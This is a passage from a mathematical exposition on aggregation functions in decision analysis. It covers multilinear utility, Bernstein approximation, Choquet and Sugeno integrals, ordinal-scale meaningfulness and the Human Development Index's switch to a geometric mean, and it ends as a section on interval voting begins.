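The sign of the product term shows whether the attributes are complements or substitutes. If k₁ + k₂ is less than 1, the product term is positive, and having both attributes at their best is worth more than the sum of having each alone. A left shoe and a right shoe are an extreme case, with k₁ = k₂ = 0 and u = u₁u₂. If k₁ + k₂ is more than 1, the product term is negative and each attribute partly replaces the other, as two routes to work do. If k₁ + k₂ = 1, the product term is zero and the utility is a weighted mean.

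A choice between two lotteries shows the sign of the product term. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both attributes are at their best or both at their worst, so the expected utility is ½. In the second, the coin decides which attribute is at its best and which is at its worst, so the expected utility is (k₁ + k₂)/2. The product term is positive for someone who prefers the first lottery.

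### How an analyst finds the constants

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes an early application at Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The decision maker was the nurse who ordered blood for the blood bank. If the nurse ordered too much, some blood passed its legal lifetime of 21 days, and if the nurse ordered too little, doctors could not get what they requested. Keeney checked utility independence for the two attributes, wastage and shortage, and fitted a function of the form above.

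The procedure works as follows, with invented numbers. The analyst asks the nurse to compare two prospects. One is the best level of wastage with the worst level of shortage, for certain. The other is a gamble that gives the best level of both with probability p and the worst level of both otherwise. The analyst varies p until the nurse is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is p, so if the nurse is indifferent at p = 0.6, then k₁ = 0.6. The same question with the attributes exchanged might give k₂ = 0.7. The coefficient of the product is then 1 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.3, and

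u = 0.6u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.3u₁u₂.

Questions about one attribute at a time determine u₁ and u₂. If the nurse finds a level of wastage as good as an even chance of the best and worst levels, that level has u₁ = 0.5. Further questions of the same kind find the levels with u₁ = 0.25 and u₁ = 0.75.

The analyst can also use the function to predict the nurse's answers to new questions. Since k₁ + k₂ = 1.3, the nurse should prefer an even chance of one attribute or the other being at its best, with an expected utility of 0.65, to the all-or-nothing gamble, with an expected utility of 0.5. If the nurse prefers the all-or-nothing gamble, either one of the earlier answers was wrong or the independence assumptions do not hold.

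The constants depend on the range of each attribute. If the worst shortage under consideration is 2% instead of 20%, removing it matters less and k₂ is smaller. So it makes no sense to ask how important shortage is without naming a range. Keeney (1975) reports in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde made this mistake in 1972, when its planning committee weighted twelve objectives without explicitly considering their ranges. The firm's additive formula also could not represent overlap between objectives or evaluate policies with uncertain results.

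One of Woodward-Clyde's attributes shows why the inputs must be utilities and not raw measurements. The firm measured training by the average number of degrees per professional, from 1 if everyone had only a bachelor's degree to 3 if everyone had a doctorate. The committee thought the best level was somewhere in between, so the aggregation function would not be monotone if its input were the average itself. It is monotone in the utility of that average.

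With more attributes, the number of constants becomes a problem. The multilinear form for n attributes has a value at each of 2ⁿ corners, two of which are fixed at 0 and 1. With ten attributes, the analyst would have to ask about 1,022 others. Under stronger independence assumptions, Keeney obtained a multiplicative form that needs only n constants:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ),

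where setting every utility to 1 determines K. For three attributes with k₁ = k₂ = k₃ = 0.5, K is about −0.764. Two attributes at their best with the third at its worst then have a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.764 · 0.25 ≈ 0.81, without any further question. The price is that every pair of attributes must interact in the same direction. Keeney considered the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for about four or more attributes.

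The full multilinear form is still manageable with three attributes. Yntema and Klem, whose study Keeney summarises, used it to model how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from cloud height, visibility and the fuel that would remain. Each pilot chose the safer situation in each of forty pairs, and the researchers compared these choices with those implied by the pilot's utility function. They found the results satisfactory, though Keeney's summary gives no rate of agreement.

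### Criticism of the multilinear form

Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared formulas for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. A weighted mean can recommend a very safe drug even if it has no benefit. In one of their illustrations, the multilinear form is 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂, where u₁ measures benefit and u₂ safety. The product term rewards drugs that are both beneficial and safe, but a perfectly safe drug with no benefit still scores 0.4.

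A useless but perfectly safe drug scores (0, 1) on benefit and safety. The equally weighted mean ranks it above a drug that scores 0.4 on both, by 0.5 to 0.4, and so does the multilinear form, by 0.4 to 0.352. The product √(u₁u₂) gives the useless drug 0. In simulations, Menzies and colleagues found that product formulas gave more intuitive recommendations than either alternative in most scenarios. However, they fixed the coefficient of the multilinear form's product term in advance so that every model had the same number of weights. A coefficient of 1 would have turned the multilinear form into u₁u₂, which gives every useless drug 0. Their finding is therefore evidence against weak product terms, not against multilinear functions in general.

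A positive product term also rewards balance. With 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂, a student with grades (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.4 and one with (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.336, although their average grades are equal. *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the multilinear model ranks the student with balanced grades first.

Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick object that the multilinear form is not idempotent. In the blood-bank example, u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 gives 0.3 + 0.35 − 0.075 = 0.575. They want criteria on a common scale, so that scoring 0.5 on every criterion gives an overall score of 0.5. This is reasonable for examination marks, but less so for utilities. An attribute with utility 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between its best and worst levels. Two such attributes are as good as two separate tosses, which give each of the four combinations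 of best and worst levels with probability ¼, so the expected utility is (0 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1)/4 = 0.575. To get 0.5, as idempotence requires, a single toss would have to decide both attributes.

For simple games, the multilinear extension is idempotent only if one agent is a dictator. Let Aₖ be the number of winning coalitions with k members. Then f(t, …, t) is the sum of the terms Aₖtᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Idempotence requires this sum to equal t, as it does for a dictator's game. The coefficients are unique, so any game with an idempotent extension has the same counts Aₖ as a dictator's game. Hence A₁ = 1, so some agent wins alone. By monotonicity, every coalition containing that agent wins. Exactly Aₖ of these coalitions have k members, so no other coalition wins.

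Majority rule, for instance, turns three reports of 0.9 into 0.972. If the reports are the chances that three independent jurors judge correctly, 0.972 is the chance that the majority does. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this increase.

### Approximating every simple aggregation function

The multilinear extension uses only the corner values of a function. Values on a finer grid give a closer approximation. For a simple aggregation function f and a whole number m, the Bernstein polynomial Bₘ is the sum, over all grid points (k₁/m, …, kₙ/m) with each kᵢ from 0 to m, of

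f(k₁/m, …, kₙ/m) · (product over i of C(m, kᵢ) xᵢ^kᵢ (1 − xᵢ)^(m − kᵢ)),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from m. Sergei Bernstein introduced the one-variable version in 1912 to prove that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval.

These polynomials can also be interpreted in terms of votes. Let each agent i cast m independent votes, each a yes with probability xᵢ, and let Kᵢ be that agent's number of yes votes. Then Bₘ(x) is the expected value of f(K₁/m, …, Kₙ/m). When m = 1, Bₘ is the multilinear extension.

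**Theorem.** If f is a simple aggregation function, so is every Bₘ, and Bₘ converges uniformly to f as m grows.

If every xᵢ is 0, all votes are no and the output is f(0, …, 0) = 0. If every xᵢ is 1, all votes are yes and the output is 1.

To show monotonicity, we draw a random number from [0,1] for each vote and count the vote as a yes if the number is at most xᵢ. Raising xᵢ while keeping the same random numbers can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse, so no Kᵢ falls, and neither does f(K₁/m, …, Kₙ/m). Since this holds for every draw, the expected value does not fall either.

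For convergence, choose any ε > 0. A continuous function on the closed cube is uniformly continuous, so there is a δ > 0 such that f changes by less than ε/2 when every input changes by less than δ. The share Kᵢ/m has mean xᵢ and variance at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, it differs from xᵢ by δ or more with probability at most 1/(4mδ²). Since f never changes by more than 1,

|Bₘ(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε/2 + n/(4mδ²)

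at every point x. This is less than ε once m exceeds n/(2εδ²). ∎

| m | Minimum at (½, ½) | Median at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.532 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.505 |
| Exact value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Convergence is slow where f has a kink. The minimum has a kink at (½, ½), where B₁₀₀ is 0.472 instead of 0.5, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The polynomial also needs (m + 1)ⁿ grid values, so the theorem is more useful for proofs than for computation.

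If f treats all agents alike, ignores an agent or equals its own dual, then so does its Bernstein polynomial Bₘ. If f is a weighted mean, Bₘ equals f, because the expected value of Kᵢ/m is xᵢ.

They do not generally keep idempotence, as the values for the minimum show. The diagonal Bₘ(t, …, t) is a non-constant, monotone polynomial, so it is strictly increasing and has an inverse. Applying this inverse restores idempotence, but the result is usually no longer a polynomial. Some monotone polynomials other than weighted means are idempotent, such as (x + y)/2 + (x − y)²/4, whose partial derivatives are never negative on the unit square.

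A nonconstant polynomial also cannot have flat regions, because a polynomial that is constant on any small square is constant everywhere. This rules out the capped sum min(x + y, 1), which equals 1 on half of the unit square.

Polynomials are differentiable, so by Border and Jordan's result the only strategy-proof ones in the class are dictatorships of the form f(x) = xᵢ.

Agents can manipulate every other polynomial. Under the majority polynomial, if agents 1 and 2 report 0.2 and 0.5, agent 3, whose peak is 0.9, can raise the result from 0.55 to 0.6 by reporting 1 instead of 0.9. But if a polynomial is within ε of a strategy-proof function everywhere, an agent who wants the result as near as possible to their peak can bring it at most 2ε nearer by misreporting. This is because misreporting cannot bring the strategy-proof function's result nearer to the peak, and the polynomial differs from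 that function by at most ε both before and after the misreport.

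## Interacting criteria and ordinal scales in decision analysis, 1974 to the present

The multilinear utility function uses product terms to represent attributes that complement or replace each other. Fuzzy measurement, a field that grew out of Michio Sugeno's 1974 doctoral thesis at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, approached the same problem by giving weights to sets of agents as well as to single agents. The agents are usually criteria, such as the subjects in a school report or the features of a product.

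### What a weighted mean assumes

In a weighted mean, an extra mark in one subject adds the same amount to the overall score regardless of the marks in the other subjects. Michel Grabisch gives an example where this can be a problem. A school marks students out of 20 in three subjects and, because it emphasises science, gives the subjects weights of 3, 3 and 2.

| Subject | Student A | Student B | Student C |
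|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (weight 3) | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Physics (weight 3) | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Literature (weight 2) | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Weighted mean | 15.25 | 12.75 | 14.625 |

Suppose the school prefers students without a weak subject, and so wants C ahead of A. If each science has weight w and literature has weight v, A scores 34w + 10v and C scores 29w + 15v. C comes first only if v is larger than w, which contradicts the emphasis on science. Marichal's explanation, in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, is that students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics too, so the mean counts much the same ability twice.

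These three students alone do not rule out every kind of weighted mean. The weighted harmonic mean with the same weights gives C 14.61, A 14.44 and B 12.10, which is the order the school wants. But all quasi-arithmetic means share a more basic limitation. If two students have equal marks in mathematics, those terms cancel when we compare their means. So if one has 16 in physics and 10 in literature and the other has 12 and 14, their ranking is the same whatever their shared mathematics mark. Decision analysts call this preferential independence. The school may not want it, because it may care more about literature among excellent mathematicians and look for ability in physics among weak ones.

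### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity is a function μ that gives every set of agents a weight between 0 and 1. The empty set has weight 0, the set of all agents has weight 1, and adding agents to a set never lowers its weight. Sugeno called such functions fuzzy measures. A simple game is a capacity whose only values are 0 and 1.

For the school, Grabisch gave each science alone a weight of 0.45 and literature alone a weight of 0.3, which keeps the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. The two sciences together get only 0.5, because they overlap. One science with literature gets 0.9, more than the sum of their separate weights.

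The Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953, uses these weights to compute an overall score. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, build it by dividing a list of scores into layers. For student A, all three subjects reach 10 marks, and their joint weight is 1, so this layer contributes 10. Only mathematics and physics reach the next 6 marks, which contribute 6 · 0.5 = 3. Only mathematics reaches the last 2 marks, which contribute 2 · 0.45 = 0.9. The total is 13.9.

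| Student | Calculation | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 6 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.45 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 + 2 · 0.9 + 6 · 0.3 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 + 1 · 0.9 | 14.9 |

C now comes first and B is still last. (Marichal prints 14.6 for C, which does not follow from the capacity but gives the same order.)

In general, arrange the reports from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, set x₍₀₎ = 0, and let A₍ᵢ₎ be the set of agents from position i upwards. Then

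C(x) = sum over i from 1 to n of (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · μ(A₍ᵢ₎).

If the school uses a Choquet integral, its ranking need not satisfy preferential independence. When both students have 18 in mathematics, the one with 16 in physics and 10 in literature scores 13.9, and the one with 12 in physics and 14 in literature scores 15.6. When both have 8 in mathematics, the first scores 12.5 and the second 12.2, so the order reverses. Murofushi and Sugeno proved that if at least three criteria matter, a Choquet integral satisfies preferential independence for every set of criteria only when it is a weighted mean.

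Every Choquet integral on [0,1]ⁿ is an idempotent simple aggregation function. While the order of the reports stays the same, raising x₍ᵢ₎ changes the output at the rate μ(A₍ᵢ₎) − μ(A₍ᵢ₊₁₎) (with μ(A₍ₙ₊₁₎) = 0), which is never negative because μ is monotone. When two reports are equal, both orders give the same output because the layer between them has height 0. The function is therefore continuous and monotone. If all reports equal t, only the first layer has a positive height, and the output is t.

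The Choquet integral and the multilinear extension both equal the capacity at the corners of the cube. At any point inside the cube, the Choquet integral uses at most n of the capacity's non-zero values, while the multilinear extension can use all of them. Grabisch and Labreuche describe the Choquet integral as the linear interpolation between corners that uses the fewest corners.

The layers also explain the Choquet integral's axioms. Additivity, the condition that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), characterises the weighted mean. David Schmeidler, an economist who used the Choquet integral to study choice under uncertainty, required additivity only when x and y are comonotonic, meaning that some ordering of the agents makes both lists increasing.

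**Theorem (Schmeidler).** A weakly monotone function f with f(1, …, 1) = 1 is a Choquet integral if and only if it is additive for comonotonic lists.

We can derive the formula from the axioms by writing x as a sum of layers. Layer i equals x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎ for the agents in A₍ᵢ₎ and 0 for the rest. The layers are comonotonic, so f(x) is the sum of their outputs. For a fixed set A, the output of a layer of height c is additive and monotone in c, so it is c times the output at height 1, by the argument used for weighted means. If μ(A) denotes the output at height 1, the sum is the Choquet integral.

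### Weights for agents and weights for ranks

Collecting the terms with the same report gives a second form of the integral:

C(x) = sum over i of x₍ᵢ₎ · (μ(A₍ᵢ₎) − μ(A₍ᵢ₊₁₎)).

The bracket is the weight that the agent in position i adds to the agents above it. If μ is additive, so that the weight of a set is the sum of its members' weights, the bracket is the agent's own weight and the Choquet integral is a weighted mean.

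If μ depends only on the number of agents in a set, the bracket depends only on the position i. The result is an ordered weighted average, which Ronald Yager proposed in 1988:

OWA(x) = ω₁x₍₁₎ + … + ωₙx₍ₙ₎, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

In an ordered weighted average, ω₁ is the weight on the lowest report, whoever makes it. With three reports, the weights (1, 0, 0) give the minimum, (0, 1, 0) the median and (0, 0, 1) the maximum. A competition that drops the highest and lowest of five marks and averages the rest uses the weights (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). Marichal reports Grabisch's result that the ordered weighted averages are exactly the Choquet integrals that treat all agents alike.

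Yager derived the weights from words such as "most". The user chooses an increasing function Q with Q(0) = 0 and Q(1) = 1, where Q(k/n) is the score of an option that fully satisfies k of n criteria and fails the others. With Q(t) = t² and three criteria, an option scores 1/9 for satisfying one criterion and 4/9 for satisfying two. The weights, starting with the lowest report, are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) the result is 0.378, while the ordinary mean is 0.533.

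An ordered weighted average can reward balance, but it gives the same score to a student with 18 in mathematics and 10 in literature as to one with the marks reversed. The general Choquet integral can reward balance and also treat the two subjects differently.

### Checking what a capacity implies

Users of a capacity can easily miss its consequences. One check is the Shapley value, the average weight that a criterion adds when criteria join in random order; for simple games it is the Shapley–Shubik index. In the school example, Marichal obtains 0.292 for each science and 0.417 for literature. Literature is therefore the most important subject, even though the capacity is meant for a scientific school. Adding literature to a single science raises the weight from 0.45 to 0.9, whereas adding the second science raises it only to 0.5.

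A related index measures the interaction between two criteria i and j. For each set T of other criteria, it takes

μ(T ∪ {i, j}) − μ(T ∪ {i}) − μ(T ∪ {j}) + μ(T),

and averages the results. For mathematics and physics the value is −0.4 without literature and −0.5 with it, so the index is −0.45. A negative index means overlap and a positive one means that the criteria support each other. For literature with either science it is 0.10.

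A third check is how tolerant the rule is. Marichal measures this by where the rule's average output falls between the average output of the minimum, which scores 0, and that of the maximum, which scores 1. The school's capacity scores 0.583, which is slightly tolerant, although the school wanted to avoid weak points. If weakness in one subject must always keep the total low, the school can make that subject a veto, so that the output never exceeds the mark in that subject. A subject is a veto exactly when all the other subjects together have weight 0.

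### The Sugeno integral

Sugeno's own integral combines scores and weights by comparison instead of multiplication. With the reports in increasing order as before,

S(x) = max over i of min( x₍ᵢ₎, μ(A₍ᵢ₎) ).

The Sugeno integral is the highest level t such that the agents who report at least t have a joint weight of at least t. Similarly, a scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.

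On the unit scale, student A's marks are (0.9, 0.8, 0.5). A scores at least 0.5 in every subject and at least 0.8 in the two sciences, but the sciences have a joint weight of 0.5. A scores 0.9 only in mathematics, which has a weight of 0.45 on its own. The Sugeno integral is therefore 0.5. B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.75, so C still comes first, but B is now ahead of A. The calculation compares marks directly with weights, which makes sense only if a mark of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 express the same level. Grabisch did not choose the weights with that comparison in mind.

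The Sugeno integral is a weighted lattice polynomial in disguise. The max–min form that also describes strategy-proof voting rules is

f(x) = max over all sets T of min( μ(T), min of xᵢ over i in T ).

If the lowest report in any set T is in position i, then T is contained in A₍ᵢ₎, so μ(T) ≤ μ(A₍ᵢ₎) and the term for T cannot exceed the term for A₍ᵢ₎. So only the n sets A₍ᵢ₎ matter, and the max–min form reduces to Sugeno's formula. The corner values of an idempotent weighted lattice polynomial form a capacity, so the Sugeno integrals are exactly the idempotent weighted lattice polynomials. Couceiro and Waldhauser (2011) define Sugeno integrals this way in *Axiomatizations and Factorizations of Sugeno Utility Functions*.

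The Choquet and Sugeno integrals coincide only for capacities whose only values are 0 and 1. If a set of criteria has weight m, and each criterion in it scores m while all other criteria score 0, the Choquet integral is m² and the Sugeno integral is m, which are equal only if m is 0 or 1. Marichal (2000), in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Sugeno integral*, proves that the functions belonging to both families are the lattice polynomials without constants, one for each simple game.

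Both integrals also apply to choice under uncertainty, where the "agents" are possible states of the world and the inputs are an action's results in each state. *The use of the discrete Sugeno integral in decision-making*, a survey of both applications, notes that idempotence is a separate axiom when there are several criteria but is built into the framework under uncertainty, because an action with the same result in every state is worth as much as that result.

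### Scale types

The appropriate integral depends on what the numbers mean. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the relabellings that leave their information unchanged.

| Scale | Allowed relabelling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | x ↦ rx with r > 0 | mass in kilograms or pounds |
| Interval | x ↦ rx + s with r > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | air quality from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent) |

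A statement about measurements is meaningful if no allowed relabelling changes whether it is true. "Today's temperature is twice yesterday's" is not meaningful in Celsius, because it can become false in Fahrenheit.

For two agents, an interval scale leads directly to the Choquet integral. Suppose f is monotone and f(rx + s) = r·f(x) + s, where the relabelling applies to both reports. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then (x₁, x₂) is (0, 1) multiplied by x₂ − x₁ and shifted by x₁, so

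f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) · f(0, 1).

This is the Choquet integral with μ({2}) = f(0, 1), and the other case is similar. With three agents there are other solutions, such as min(x₁, (x₂ + x₃)/2). At (0.5, 1, 0) this function gives 0.5, while the Choquet integral with the same corner values gives 0.25.

An ordinal scale excludes much more. Suppose three referees grade two projects, X and Y. The first set of labels below uses 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for four grades, and the second relabels them 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. This example adds a third referee to one of Marichal's.

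| Project | First labels | Mean | Median | Second labels | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.567 | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.567 | 0.8 |

The mean ranks Y above X under the first labels and X above Y under the second, although no referee has changed a grade. The median ranks Y above X under both. With an even number of referees, this holds for the lower and upper medians but not for their average.

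### Marichal's theorem

A function is comparison meaningful on an ordinal scale if relabelling all inputs in the same way never changes which of two lists has the higher output, or whether they tie.

**Theorem (Marichal).** A continuous, idempotent function on [0,1]ⁿ is comparison meaningful on a single ordinal scale if and only if it is a lattice polynomial, that is, a function built from the inputs with minimum and maximum and no constants.

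Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, credit Yanovskaya with the first proof, for functions on the whole real line. The theorem does not assume monotonicity, which Marichal and Mathonet (1999), in *On Comparison Meaningfulness of Aggregation Functions*, derive from the other conditions. The argument is shorter for a simple aggregation function, which is monotone by definition. Let φ be a continuous, strictly increasing relabelling of [0,1] that keeps 0 and 1 fixed, and write φ(x) for the list x with φ applied to every report.

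First, relabelling the reports relabels the output in the same way. Let m = f(x). By idempotence, f(m, …, m) is also m, so the lists x and (m, …, m) tie. They must still tie after relabelling, so f(φ(x)) = f(φ(m), …, φ(m)) = φ(m).

Second, the output m is always one of the reports. It lies between the lowest and the highest report because f is monotone and idempotent. If it lay strictly between two neighbouring reports, we could choose a φ that moves m but leaves every report unchanged. The output would then have to be both m and φ(m), which is impossible.

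Now let t > 0 be one of the reports, and take a relabelling that sends t and everything above it to 1, and the next lower report and everything below that to 0. (If t is the lowest report, the relabelling sends only 0 to 0.) This relabelling is not strictly increasing, but it is a limit of relabellings that are, so the first step applies to it by continuity. It turns the list into a corner of the cube, where the agents who reported at least t have 1 and the others have 0. The output at that corner is 1 if f(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise. So f(x) is at least t exactly when the agents who report at least t form a winning coalition in the simple game given by f's corner values, which means that f is a lattice polynomial.

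The converse is easy, because an increasing relabelling commutes with minimum and maximum. ∎

If the function must also treat all agents alike, only the order statistics remain (the lowest report, the second lowest and so on). For an odd number of agents, the median is the only order statistic that equals its own dual.

Marichal himself raised the objection that continuity seems out of place on an ordinal scale, since it refers to distances. He and Mesiar later gave it an ordinal meaning. On a scale with finitely many grades, the corresponding condition is that moving one report to a neighbouring grade moves the output by at most one grade. Without continuity the theorem fails, though for monotone functions it fails only on the boundary of the cube. An example is the rule that returns 1 if anyone reports 1 and the minimum otherwise.

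The theorem also assumes that all agents use the same scale. If each agent's scale can change independently, the only continuous, idempotent and comparison meaningful functions are the dictatorships f(x) = xᵢ. Even the minimum is ruled out, because comparing one agent's "good" with another's "fair" is no longer meaningful. A committee that grades candidates in words therefore needs to agree on what the words mean.

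### Importance on an ordinal scale

Lattice polynomials allow little variation in the importance of criteria. If an option is perfect on some criteria and worthless on the rest, its overall grade is always the best or the worst on the scale. To address this, Marichal gives each set of criteria a weight on the same scale as the scores, so that any relabeling of the grades applies to both. If the function is continuous and comparison meaningful in scores and weights jointly, and idempotent in the scores, it must be a Sugeno integral.

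Marichal illustrates this with a university that grades job candidates C, B, A2 or A1, from worst to best, on research, teaching and an interview. The decision maker first grades hypothetical candidates who are perfect on some criteria and worst on the others. Perfect research alone earns B, perfect research and teaching earn A2, and perfect teaching and interview without research earn only C. A perfect interview adds nothing to perfect research unless teaching is also good. With s, t and v for the three scores on the common scale, the answers give

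f = max{ min(B, s), min(A2, s, t), min(s, t, v) }.

The decision maker also has to place the grades for each criterion on the common scale. "Satisfactory" maps to the top grade in teaching but only to B in research. A candidate with excellent research, satisfactory teaching and a medium interview gets A2. If teaching falls to "very weak", the candidate gets B. Research is a veto criterion because s appears in every term.

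A Sugeno integral, which can work with purely ordinal data, can represent preferences that satisfy preferential independence only if one criterion decides everything. Anyone who uses it to take several criteria into account must therefore accept interaction between them. Under preferential independence, a Choquet integral becomes a weighted mean, which still uses all the criteria.

### The Human Development Index

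The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines three numbers between 0 and 1, for health, education and income. In the 2010 Human Development Report, the programme switched from one simple aggregation function, the arithmetic mean, to another, the geometric mean.

One reason was that an arithmetic mean lets a high value in one dimension make up for a low value in another at a constant rate. A country with indices (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) has an arithmetic mean of 0.7 and ranks above one with (0.7, 0.7, 0.65), whose mean is 0.683. The geometric means are 0.624 and 0.683, so the more balanced country ranks first. Another reason given in the report was that a 1% fall in any of the three indices should have the same effect on the total, as it does under a geometric mean.

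Another advantage of the geometric mean is that the choice of maximum values does not affect the ranking. Each index measures a country's distance from a fixed minimum as a share of the distance between that minimum and a maximum, so raising the maximum life expectancy multiplies every health index by the same factor. All the geometric means then change by a common factor and the ranking stays the same, whereas a ranking by arithmetic means can change. As Marichal and Mesiar recount, products of powers are the only continuous rules that suit ratio scales with independent units. However, the minimum values, which in 2010 were 20 years of life and an income of $163 a head, were conventions too, and changing them can alter the ranking under either mean.

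The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised the new formula in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). Because the income index uses the logarithm of income, we can calculate how much extra income raises the index as much as one more year of life. For a country with income Y and life expectancy L, the amount is about

Y · ln(Y/163) / (L − 20) dollars a head.

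For Zimbabwe, with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, this is about 50 cents. With the same three indices and an arithmetic mean, it would be about $18. The choice of mean matters much less for a country with an income of $40,000 and a life expectancy of 80, where the figure is about $3,700, compared with $4,100 under the arithmetic mean. Ravallion objected that a poor country's index could rise while its health system collapsed, as long as its economy grew a little. He also thought the index gave extra schooling too high a value, and preferred a formula that applies a concave function to each component and adds the results.

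Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the report, replied that the index measures people's capabilities and does not put a price on life. They argued that an extra dollar expands a poor person's choices far more than a rich person's, so we should expect a low dollar figure in a poor country. This is a fair answer to the comparison between rich and poor countries, but the logarithm already accounts for money being worth more to the poor. The fall from $18 to 50 cents comes from the geometric mean, which is very sensitive to an input close to 0. Zimbabwe's income index was only 0.012 because its income was just above the minimum. The 2011 report lowered that minimum to $100, which would raise the figure for the same income and life expectancy to about $3.70.

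The geometric mean rewards balance among all three dimensions equally, so it cannot represent two of them as overlapping and the third as complementary, as the school's capacity does.

### The cost of a capacity

A capacity for n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 free values, as many as the multilinear utility function. Users have reduced this number in several ways.

Sugeno's λ-measures need only one weight for each criterion. For sets S and T with no common member, they satisfy

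μ(S ∪ T) = μ(S) + μ(T) + λ · μ(S) · μ(T),

where the requirement that all criteria together have weight 1 determines λ. This is Keeney's multiplicative utility formula applied to sets of criteria. Because of the limitation it shares with that formula, it cannot represent the school, where the sciences overlap but each supports literature. The method remains in use. *Solar Panel Selection using Extended WASPAS* (2025) combines a λ-measure with a Choquet integral to compare solar panels, using scores that also record uncertainty.

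Grabisch's 2-additive capacities allow each pair its own interaction but no further effects for larger sets. The Choquet integral then has the form

C(x) = sum of aᵢxᵢ over single criteria + sum of aᵢⱼ · min(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs.

The coefficients must sum to 1 and must keep the capacity monotone. Ten criteria need 54 free numbers instead of 1,022. The school's capacity is not quite 2-additive, but lowering the weight of one science with literature from 0.9 to 0.85 makes it so. With M, P and L for the three marks, the score is

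0.45M + 0.45P + 0.3L − 0.4·min(M, P) + 0.1·min(M, L) + 0.1·min(P, L).

The students then get 13.9, 13.5 and 14.85, in the same order as before.

To determine the capacity's values, Grabisch and Labreuche recommend asking about hypothetical options that are satisfactory on some criteria and unsatisfactory on the others, since the values of these options are the values of the capacity. However, such options can be hard to imagine, and the analyst must first make sure that "satisfactory" means the same level on every criterion.

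Another approach is to learn the capacity from examples. Grabisch and Roubens describe the standard method in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*. The decision maker gives overall scores to a number of options, and a computer finds the monotone capacity whose Choquet integral fits those scores with the smallest total squared error. Once each option's scores on the criteria are sorted, the Choquet integral is linear in the values of the capacity, so finding the capacity is a standard quadratic optimisation problem.

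A few examples, however, leave many of the weights undetermined. Suppose we know only the marks of students A, B and C and their overall scores of 13.9, 13.6 and 14.9. From C's score we can deduce that physics and literature together have weight 0.9, and then from B's that literature alone has weight 0.3. From A's we learn only that six times the weight of mathematics and physics together plus twice the weight of mathematics alone equals 3.9, so the weight of the pair could be anything from about 0.49 to 0.65. We know nothing about the weight of physics alone, or of mathematics and literature together, beyond the limits set by monotonicity.

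Grabisch and Roubens report that the optimisation can return implausible capacities with many values near 0 or 1 when there is too little data. One of Grabisch's algorithms starts from the arithmetic mean and keeps values the data do not affect as close to it as monotonicity allows. A second method needs only a ranking of the options and some information about the importance and interaction of the criteria.

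Recent work also uses these functions inside machine-learning models. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) applies Choquet integrals to image classifiers that first score an image on concepts people can name. It notes that each input's Shapley value has an exact formula when the capacity is 2-additive, while general-purpose explanation methods have to approximate it.

*A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) concerns networks whose signals take only two values. A neuron is a weighted game if its weights are non-negative and it outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The paper expresses such a neuron as a Sugeno integral with a capacity of 0s and 1s. Sugeno integrals can also be written as lists of rules, such as "if research and teaching are both at least A2, the overall grade is at least A2", which makes the neuron easier to interpret. But the list can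 be very long. A neuron that activates when at least 11 of its 20 equally weighted inputs are 1 requires 167,960 rules, one for each minimal set of inputs that activates it.

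## Voting on an interval and measuring each agent's importance, 2003 to 2018

A simple game suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether to admit a new member. A committee setting a tax rate or a spending limit has to choose a number, but a yes-or-no rule can only accept or reject a number already proposed.

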